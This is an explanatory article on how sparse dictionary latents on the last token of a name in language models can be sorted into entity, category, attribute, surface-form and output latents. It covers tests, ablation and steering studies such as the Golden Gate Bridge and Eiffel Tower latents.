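# Which sparse dictionary latents fire on a named subject: entity, category and attribute

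## How a sparse dictionary describes the tokens of a name

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse dictionary rewrites this list as a sum of a few components, called latents, chosen from thousands or millions. Many latents have a meaning that a reader can recognise from the texts that activate them. In dictionaries for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to tourist attractions in general. The latents active on a name therefore give a partial inventory of how the model represents the thing named. Some belong to that one entity, some to a category it falls under, and some to a single attribute, such as its country.

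### Why the last token of the name

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name can break into several: "Pietro Mennea", for instance, into Piet, ro, Men and nea. For every token the model keeps an activation vector, 768 numbers long in the small version of GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector they started from:

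x(after the layer) = x(before it) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running sum, a vector at each token that every layer adds to. Attention only uses the current and earlier tokens, so in "Golden Gate Bridge" the vector at "Golden" can't include information from the word "Bridge". Within the name, only the vector at the last token can draw on all three words.

Early evidence that models use the last token of a name comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 and GPT-J. Geva and colleagues found the 50 vocabulary words that scored highest for the vector at each of several positions, then measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions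 they tried. For "Joe Montana", the words included NFL, quarterback and football. Most of this came from the early MLP layers, since cancelling their updates cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

Later work still points to the last subject token, with some qualifications. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more at that token than the MLP layers do. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, ran prompts such as "The capital of France is" on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 models and replaced the vector at "France" with the one from "Japan". In early and middle layers, the answer switched to Tokyo, or its equivalent in other prompts, 90–100% of the time. In late layers this dropped to 2–4%, because the information that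 decides the answer had already moved to the end of the prompt. The name's token may still hold plenty of information in those late layers, even though editing it there rarely changes the answer.

The last token of a name doesn't hold all the information about it either. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector that makes a model spell out a name from its last token's activation alone. The best models recovered up to 65% of names exactly, against 9% for random three-token strings. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens did better. The 65% is roughly a lower bound, since an output of "New York City" counts as a failure if the text had "NYC". A study that reads only the last token will probably miss some information, especially for rare names, where recovery was worst.

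### Directions in superposition

Sparse dictionaries rest on the hypothesis that a model stores each feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The vector at "Bridge" would then be roughly the sum of the directions for the features that apply there. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that can produce text about every large city and every well-known physicist presumably needs many more. The superposition hypothesis holds that models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

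*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how two dimensions can represent three features. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, measuring along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the correct values exactly. But if all three features are equally present, they sum to zero, which is indistinguishable from no features being present. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare. Entities suit it rather well because a single token seldom names two of them.

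A feature need not be a single direction. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary will still return some set of latents in such a case, which is one reason to distinguish a "latent", meaning a unit of the dictionary, from a "feature".

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing in the usual sense: its middle layer is wider than its input, but almost all of it is zero at any moment. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer model, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The equations here follow the second of these. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes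 how strongly each latent i fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, bᵢ is a bias, usefully thought of as a threshold when it is negative, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' own directions dᵢ, each scaled by its firing strength, together with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

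L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Minimising it alone would lead to using every latent that helped at all. The second term, the sparsity penalty, increases with each unit of firing, so a latent is worth using only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty also includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise shrink the firing strengths and lengthen the directions to match, which would make the penalty vanish while leaving x̂ unchanged. The loss contains no reference to bridges, cities or countries. If a latent ends up standing for one of them, that is because it helped rebuild frequently recurring vectors with a small penalty.

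For example, suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has four latents, with c = 0, every bias equal to −0.5, and each latent's encoder vector equal to its decoder direction. At the last token of a name, the model has added 4 units of the first direction to 5 units of the second, which gives x = (4, 3, 4).

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
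| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 fire, but latent 4 does not, even though its direction overlaps with both of theirs. The rebuilt vector is 3.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 2.7, 3.6), which differs from the original by (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 8 and the loss is 8.5.

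A perfect reconstruction would score worse, because firing strengths of 4 and 5 bring the error to zero but the penalty to 9. The penalty pulls all firing strengths towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a major drawback of the penalty. The paper's TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold and passes any value above it at full strength. Both designs still favour fewer latents. In the example, adding a single latent that points along (4, 3, 4) would lower the loss to about 6.15, and this saving later causes problems for category latents.

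### Size, sparsity and dead latents

Dictionary size is the number of latents, four in the example. L0 is the average number that fire on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all with an L0 below 300, so fewer than one latent in 100,000 fires on a typical token in the largest. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained part can affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions worsened to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A list of the latents active on a name is therefore an incomplete description, even when every entry is correct.

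Many latents also never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. They found about 2% of latents dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million of its 34 million latents live. The share of dead latents depends partly on training technique. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest dictionary after they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. The researcher chooses the dictionary size before training, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has.

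### Transcoders

A transcoder uses the same kind of encoder and decoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from the vector that enters the layer. Its error term therefore compares the prediction with the MLP's output instead of with the transcoder's own input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each for Qwen-3 models. Cross-layer transcoders also predict a latent's contribution to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

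What a latent on a name means depends on whether it comes from an SAE or a transcoder. An SAE latent in the residual stream indicates something present at that depth, whichever earlier layer put it there. A transcoder latent indicates something that one MLP layer responds to, and its decoder direction is what the layer adds in response. If an earlier layer has already added information about a country to the residual stream, an SAE may show a latent for it while the transcoder at the same depth adds nothing about countries. Researchers can compare the two on the same models because *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides both for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

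### Labels, precision and recall

Training doesn't label the latents. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly (Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20) and look for what those texts have in common. When there are millions of latents, they have a language model do this and write a short explanation of each one. They often test an explanation by checking whether a model given only that explanation can predict where the latent fires in new text.

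Precision and recall measure how well a latent matches its label. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on tokens that fit the label, and recall is the share of all tokens that fit the label on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues, who call them specificity and sensitivity, studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and precision rose from 25% at the weakest firings to 98% at strong ones. But the latent did not fire on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in a random sample, where a different Arabic latent fired instead.

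Labels made in the usual way would reveal the false alarms in such a case but not the misses, because they are based only on texts on which the latent fired. Measuring recall requires examples chosen some other way, and Templeton and colleagues say they found this hard to do at scale. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they checked the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and that latent was the most active in each.

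Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated a test of this kind. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with good explanations, 82 (about 6%) had poor recall, firing on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts do not seem to be the cause, because human judges found 79% of those that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated it. However, the test leaves out any latent that fires fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, which must exclude many latents for particular people and places. It also starts from the latent's own texts, so a latent for cities that never fires on Paris can still pass, because the new examples may not mention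 Paris either. Finding that gap requires a list of cities drawn up without looking at the latent.

Low recall can also mean that the label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well under an earlier method. Judged as a detector of "stop" it misses most cases, though it may be doing something narrower perfectly well. (Their own precision and recall figures grade the explanation as a predictor of the latent, which swaps the two terms as defined above.)

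### Ablation and steering

A latent's label is based on the texts that make it fire, so the label doesn't show whether the model uses the latent. To find out, researchers change the latent and watch the output. Ablation sets the latent to zero. In the worked example, ablating latent 1 means subtracting 3.5 × (1, 0, 0) from x, so the later layers receive (0.5, 3, 4). When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Steering adds the latent's direction or holds its firing strength at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

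Steering at that strength shows what a direction can do to a model, which may be more than it does on ordinary text. Ablation stays closer to normal operation, but it can understate a latent's role if other latents or the dictionary's reconstruction error carry the same information.

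## Telling entity, category and attribute latents apart

A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, a latent for landmarks and a latent for the word "bridge" can all fire at once on the last token of "Golden Gate Bridge", so that token alone isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in which other names they fire on, which direction they write, and what the model gets wrong without them.

| Kind | Fires on | Writes | Ablating it should weaken |
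|---|---|---|---|
| Entity latent | one person, place or thing, under any of its names | a direction specific to that entity | answers to many different questions about the entity |
| Category latent | members of a class | what the members have in common | text typical of the class, for any member |
| Attribute latent | all entities that share one fact, often from several classes | the value, such as a country | answers that depend on that fact |
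| Surface-form latent | a word or spelling, whatever it refers to | information about the word | predictions about wording, such as the rest of a set phrase |
| Output latent | tokens just before a word that is likely to come next | a push towards that word | the probability of that word |

Surface-form and output latents are easy to mistake for latents about the thing named. An output latent for "Bridge" would fire on "Gate" in "The Golden Gate", before "Bridge" appears. Researchers often label output latents "say X".

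### Matching a latent to a label

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Labelling a latent then means finding the concept whose set best matches the latent's. The paper scores each match with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

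Suppose a test list contains 100 landmarks, ten of them bridges, and a latent fires on nine of the bridges and three of the other landmarks. As a landmark latent, it has a precision of 100% but a recall of 12%, so its F1 is 0.21. As a bridge latent, it has a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 0.82. Precision alone would favour "landmark", because broadening a label can turn false alarms into correct firings but never the reverse.

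Latents and labels need not match one-to-one. In an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, three latents fire on tigers, and one of them also fires on cars. Likewise, a name can have several entity latents, and one latent can fit two unrelated labels.

To see what a latent writes, researchers often multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token. This technique, the logit lens, gives a list of tokens that the direction promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took the top 20 tokens for each of several thousand latents in Google's Gemma 2 models and computed two scores:

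- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also in its top 20.
- The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the top 20 when they amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One latent in layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promoted forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

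Input scores were typically high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were typically high in the last third. Both were low in between. This makes names harder to study because some dictionaries, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, come from the middle of the model. The promoted tokens may be less informative there, so researchers may have to rely more on firing patterns and ablation.

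### The five strongest latents on "Bridge"

Templeton and colleagues list the latents that fire most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", using their 34-million-latent dictionary. In order of strength, they are:

1. The Golden Gate Bridge itself. This is an entity latent. The deciding test is whether it fires on the bridge under other names and much less on other bridges. It does both: it responds to the bridge in several languages, and essentially all of its strongest firings are references to this bridge.
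2. The word "bridge" in several languages, such as the Russian "мосту". This is closest to a surface-form latent, although it follows the word across spellings. A useful test is a bridge without the word in its name, such as the Millau Viaduct. If the latent fires there too, it is a category latent for bridges.
3. Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate". This looks like a surface-form latent. The Golden Gate in Kyiv, a medieval gateway, would settle it, because a latent for the phrase should fire there and a latent for the area around the San Francisco strait should not.
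4. The word "Bridge" in names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". This combines a category with a surface form. Stamford Bridge, a football stadium in London, helps to separate them. A latent for named bridges should fire on the Millau Viaduct but not on the stadium, and a latent for the wording should do the reverse.
5. Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. This is a category latent, and these examples already rule out the word "bridge" as the trigger. The remaining test is a list of landmarks drawn up in advance, together with famous names that are not landmarks, in case the latent simply responds to fame.

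Only the entity latent has gone through the test given for it. The other classifications rest on short published descriptions and could change.

No attribute latent is in the top five, although the model surely has information about the bridge's location. When Templeton and colleagues used a picture of the bridge and discarded latents that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift, the second and third strongest remaining latents responded to places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers. These look like attribute latents for location, which a short list ranked by firing strength can easily miss when the input is text.

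### A procedure for testing a latent

A researcher can start with every latent active on the last token of the name, then put the name in several different sentences and keep the latents that fire in all of them. The next step is to remove those that also fire on unrelated names. Templeton and colleagues found this kind of filtering very useful. It should remove many of the frequently active latents that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes, some of which track a token's position or part of speech.

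Contrasting phrases then change one property at a time. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the definitions predict the following pattern of firing on the last token of each phrase:

| Phrase | This bridge | Landmarks | In San Francisco | Word "bridge" | Phrase "Golden Gate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn Bridge | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Alcatraz | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Golden Gate Park | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
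| a small wooden bridge | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Sausalito's famous orange span | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

No two columns are the same, so in principle five phrases are enough to tell these latents apart, but in practice each row needs many examples. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when researchers change a text's meaning in a controlled way, the change in active latents does not match the conceptual change that people see. A latent that stops firing between two phrases may therefore have little to do with the property the researcher meant to vary.

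The last row tests an alias. This test is informative only if the model recognises the description, so it makes sense to first ask the model what the description refers to. For category and attribute latents, the equivalent step is to test other members from an independent list, including obscure ones. A category latent that doesn't fire on a famous member may still be a category latent, because an entity latent can fire instead.

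The causal check comes last because it takes the most compute, with a separate run of the model for each latent ablated. Templeton and colleagues often chose which latents to ablate using attribution, an estimate that takes less compute. Attribution multiplies a latent's firing strength by how much a small step along its decoder direction would change the score of one answer relative to another. In their case studies, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effect of ablation.

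One of these cases shows how ablation can separate an entity latent from attribute latents. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the measure was the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The Bryant latent was important for both questions, as the definition of an entity latent predicts.

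Firing strength would have been a poor guide here, because the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the capital prompt and the California latent the 97th. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they used other comparison answers, they sometimes found latents related to trivia questions or to places in general.

Ablation effects are often less consistent than this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each for Gemma-2-2B. An automatic search had selected latents for changing the country the model assigns to a city. The researchers removed these latents one at a time, each in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the scores of every possible next token changed. Of the 10,632 latents with enough usable contexts, only 25 changed the scores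 in one consistent direction when removed. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions.

The search seems to have been loose, which weakens the result as evidence about true attribute latents. In one dictionary it selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the total, and they can hardly all represent countries. Even a good label isn't enough to predict exactly which words will become more or less likely. It is safer to measure whether the model still answers several different questions correctly.

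### Hard cases

"Physicist" can be read as a category or an attribute. The members of the class are exactly the people whose occupation is physicist, so no list of names can separate the two readings. Location is easier to distinguish from category, because San Francisco contains bridges, islands and people, and a latent for being there should fire across all these classes. For "physicist", ablating the latent can partly settle the question. The latent is better described as an attribute if the model only gets worse at naming the person's occupation, and as a category if the model also loses other associations typical of physicists, such as a link with laboratories. The results may well be mixed, in which case the label is a matter of convention, and a study should state the convention it uses.

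A prompt containing only the subject's name is a better test for category latents than one that also states the category. Templeton and colleagues looked for concept-specific latents with prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". Attention can carry "physicist" forward to the end of the name, so a physicist latent that fires there may reflect the prompt rather than information about Feynman stored in the model's weights.

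A latent's kind also depends on the name it fires on. The California latent is an entity latent when the text is about California, but an attribute latent when it fires on the name of a bridge or a basketball player.

A latent for a category with one famous member can look like an entity latent. Suppose a latent fires on leaning towers. Most texts about leaning towers concern the one in Pisa, so the latent's 20 strongest examples might all be about that tower, and anyone reading them would label the latent "Leaning Tower of Pisa". Testing it on texts about the Garisenda tower in Bologna and the leaning steeple at Suurhusen in Germany would reveal the mistake, because it would fire on those too.

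Labels can be ambiguous in the same way. When Templeton and colleagues looked for latents specific to one concept, they would not accept "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" as a label for a Feynman latent, but would just barely accept it with "especially" instead of "such as". A borderline latent like this needs testing on other physicists of the period.

Some latents fire strongly on one entity and more weakly on related ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model represents degrees of relatedness, that the dictionary has separated the features imperfectly, or that directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere. Even a small overlap can cause interference. If an encoder vector of length 1 has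 a cosine of 0.3 with another landmark's direction, that landmark at strength 10 produces a reading of 3, which passes a threshold of 1.

They also found that setting weak firings to zero can make latents more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. So it is reasonable to call this an entity latent based on its strong firings, provided the study gives its cutoff. To test whether the weak firings matter, a researcher could ablate the latent on "Alcatraz" and see whether any of the model's answers change.

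### Sorting latents automatically

Running these tests by hand is slow, and recent work on attribution graphs has automated parts of them. An attribution graph shows which latents contribute to the model's next word on one prompt and how those latents influence each other. Even a short prompt can involve thousands of latents, so researchers group those with similar roles. The two methods below use transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, so their latents describe only what the MLP layers add, not everything present at a token.

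Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five short variations on the original prompt. They record where each latent fires on these probes and apply fixed rules in order, stopping at the first match:

1. Semantic-Dictionary: the latent peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and never has a different peak.
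2. Say-X: the latent is in layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", with a confidence of at least 0.90. Its strongest firing on a function word must also exceed its strongest firing on a content word by at least half its overall maximum.
3. Relationship: the latent fires diffusely across the probes. The exact condition is that (peak − mean)/peak has a median below 0.45.
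4. Semantic-Concept: the latent is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks on content words at least half the time, or falls short of the margin in the Say-X rule.

The probes can correct a misleading first impression of a latent. For example, one latent fires on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it fires on several function words, most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

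To check the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed one prompt's groups and amplified another's. For example, they tried to make a prompt about Colorado Springs produce Lansing, the capital of Michigan, instead of Denver. The swaps succeeded for 73% of 2,450 pairs of US states, 78% of pairs of book characters, 42% of pairs of products and 19% of pairs of paintings. Random latents, matched in number and layer, succeeded at most 8% of the time, and latents chosen only for their influence on the output succeeded at most 7% of the time. These figures use the best result for each pair across several combinations of groups and strengths. With a single combination at a fixed strength, swaps succeeded for at most 44% of the state pairs.

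The Dallas prompt also had a human-made grouping. Swaps from the other 49 states succeeded in 38 cases with that grouping and in 40 with the automatic groups. When the researchers shuffled the human labels, no swaps succeeded. Swaps with the human grouping amplified 4 latents per attempt on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. The rules are fairly stable, since moving any main threshold by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the labels.

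These roles don't correspond neatly to entity, category and attribute. A Semantic-Dictionary latent could stand for Texas or just for the word "Texas". Another latent, which Birardi and Paulo present as a concept latent for the painter Edward Hopper, may well be a category latent named after the only painter in the probes. They chose the label because the latent fires most strongly on "Hopper", but it also fires on "paintings" and "painter" in a general sentence that mentions no artist. The swaps revealed a similar problem. Amplifying the groups for Kansas made the model name the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka, and Birardi and Paulo suggest that these latents stand for cities in Kansas.

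Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to classify latents. They give it five texts that activate a latent and the tokens that the latent most promotes and suppresses, and it classifies the latent as input, output or abstract. They instruct it to name the concept itself if the latent fires on content words, and to use the label "say X" only if the latent consistently fires on function words that come before the concept X. GPT-5 mini then groups the latents by description and must keep "say X" separate from X.

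On the Dallas prompt, one latent for "capital" normally fires on the word in texts about finance, so here it is responding to the word rather than its meaning. Another latent fires on the names of states but promotes "governor", and GPT-5 mini labelled it "say governor". A rule based only on function words would miss output latents like this one, which fires on names.

Patel and colleagues measured how recognisable the labels are. Given the evidence for one latent, a language model picked the right description out of ten 80% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked which of ten latents belonged to a given group, it was right 81–83% of the time for automatic groups about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the unstated state or country in 97, and suppressing these groups made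 the correct answer less likely.

These recognition scores don't measure the latents' recall. The instructions also favour entity labels, because they call for a specific name whenever one recurs, even in a minority of the examples. A latent for leaning towers would probably get the label "Leaning Tower of Pisa".

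## Latents for one particular person, place or thing

A latent's strongest examples rarely show whether it responds to an entity or only to the entity's name. Nearly every text about Margaret Thatcher contains the word "Thatcher", so a latent for the word and a latent for the woman would have similar strongest examples. Telling them apart requires testing them on a description that omits the name, a translation, a picture or an unrelated word with a similar spelling.

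### People and countries in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known examples are the latents that Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024 for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. All six come from their 4-million-latent dictionary. Templeton and colleagues report that these latents fire on the person's name, descriptions of the person and relevant history. One of the strongest examples for the Thatcher latent is someone's memory of "watching her enter Downing St", and one for the Earhart latent mentions her attempt to fly around the world in 1937.

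Their largest dictionary has latents for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, each firing strongly only on references to that country. Many of the country latents also fire on descriptions of their country. The Rwanda latent's examples cover exports of coltan (a metal ore), the border with Tanzania and the country's ruler, Paul Kagame. One of the Belgium latent's examples is an online chat about waffles, chocolate and fries.

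These passages don't fully separate the entity from its name, because most of them contain the name or a related word such as "Icelanders". Attention can carry a name forward, so a latent that fires on "Downing St" may reflect a "Thatcher" earlier in the text. Even that would involve more than spelling, since the model would be keeping track of whom the passage is about. But showing that the model can identify a person from a description would require text that omits the name, such as "the first woman to become British prime minister".

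The ablation of the Kobe Bryant latent has a similar gap, because both prompts in that experiment gave his full name. A latent tied to the words "Kobe Bryant" could have had the same effect if later layers used it to look up facts.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The evidence is better for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested the latent on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about the bridge in languages including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They first removed any English in parentheses, because these articles often give the English name there. The Russian and Vietnamese names translate the words "golden" and "gate" instead of imitating their sound, so a latent for the English spelling would have had nothing to match. The sentences also say where the bridge is, so the model could use the location as well as the name to identify it.

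Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and the latent also fires on pictures of the bridge. This is the strongest evidence that the latent isn't tied to a word. The dictionary was trained only on text, so the model itself must represent the bridge's name and pictures of it in similar directions.

To measure how specific the Golden Gate Bridge latent is, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of its firings matched the label. It rated the strong firings as highly consistent with the label and the weak ones as less so. Overlap between directions may explain some of the weak firings on other landmarks, since the decoder directions closest to the bridge's include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. The directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further from the bridge's, and those for tourist attractions abroad,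 such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

Steering provides further evidence. In the earlier experiment, Claude described itself as the bridge when the latent was set to ten times its maximum. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024, and *Golden Gate Claude* describes some of its answers. Asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Tolls and fog are facts about this particular bridge, and neither was in the prompt. The latent's direction therefore does more than make the words "Golden Gate Bridge" likely, because the later layers process it as a reference to the bridge and add facts about the bridge that the model learned in training.

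### Later results in open models

Later work on open models has found similar latents, along with some that only appear similar. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) repeated the demonstration with the Eiffel Tower in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The dictionary for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers had one clear Eiffel Tower latent, whose highest firing strength in the training data was 4.77. Ten times that value would be about 48, but steering strengths above 20 nearly always turned the output into gibberish. The best strength was about twice the training-data maximum, or roughly half the length of a typical activation vector in that layer.

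Even near that strength, the effect depended on the prompt. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but it did not obviously mention the tower when asked for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish. Louapre then had a language model grade answers to 400 prompts, scoring each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. The harmonic mean of the three grades was 0.44 with steering, against 1.67 when Louapre instructed the model to mention the tower. Holding the latent at a fixed value, as in the Claude demonstration, worked better than adding its direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which also clamps latents, reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It is unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated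 ten times the maximum when Llama did not, though Sonnet's size may have helped.

The phrase "large metal structure" is more interesting than the grades for deciding whether the latent represents the name or the entity. The model referred to the tower without naming it, and Louapre saw this in other answers too. A latent for the word "Eiffel" would probably not have that effect.

Louapre also searched the dictionaries for seven layers, from layer 3 to layer 27, and found 19 latents that clearly stood for the Eiffel Tower, excluding latents for Paris, towers, famous landmarks and fragments such as "iff". Some repetition is expected because each layer has its own dictionary, but six of the 19 were in layer 3 alone. Steering eight of the latents at once was only marginally better than steering one, so they may be largely redundant. If so, ablating just one would understate its role.

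Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a latent that fails the test in layer 18 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its automatic label was "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but it also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected other words containing "mor". It is a surface-form latent, and the label was wrong. The dictionaries had only about 32,000 latents per layer, so there may be no latent for Morocco, in which case the closest match could be a latent for part of the word.

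Two latents for coffee, a substance and not a single entity, show how the difference affects a model's output. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket", so the intervention removed the word but kept the meaning. Another coffee latent, in layer 18, fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese. It comes from the same dictionary as the false Morocco latent, so a researcher who finds some abstract latents in a middle layer can't assume that they all are.

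A shared name can make it difficult to test whether a latent fires on an entity or on a word. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a dictionary for vectors that each summarise a whole sentence, and one of its latents fires on references to the punk band the Ramones and its members. This may be an entity latent that also fires on related people, but the members all took Ramone as a stage surname, so a latent for the word would behave the same way. Sentences that call the singer only "Joey" would be a better test.

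### Entity cells

A dictionary may not be necessary for finding such units. The MLP layers of a language model already contain units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the vector that enters the layer, multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron has the same basic form as a transcoder latent, but it is part of the model, and there are far fewer neurons than latents in a large dictionary.

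Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for single neurons that each stand for one entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Their 200 entities are popular subjects from the question-answering dataset PopQA and include 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. The results are clearest for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 neurons.

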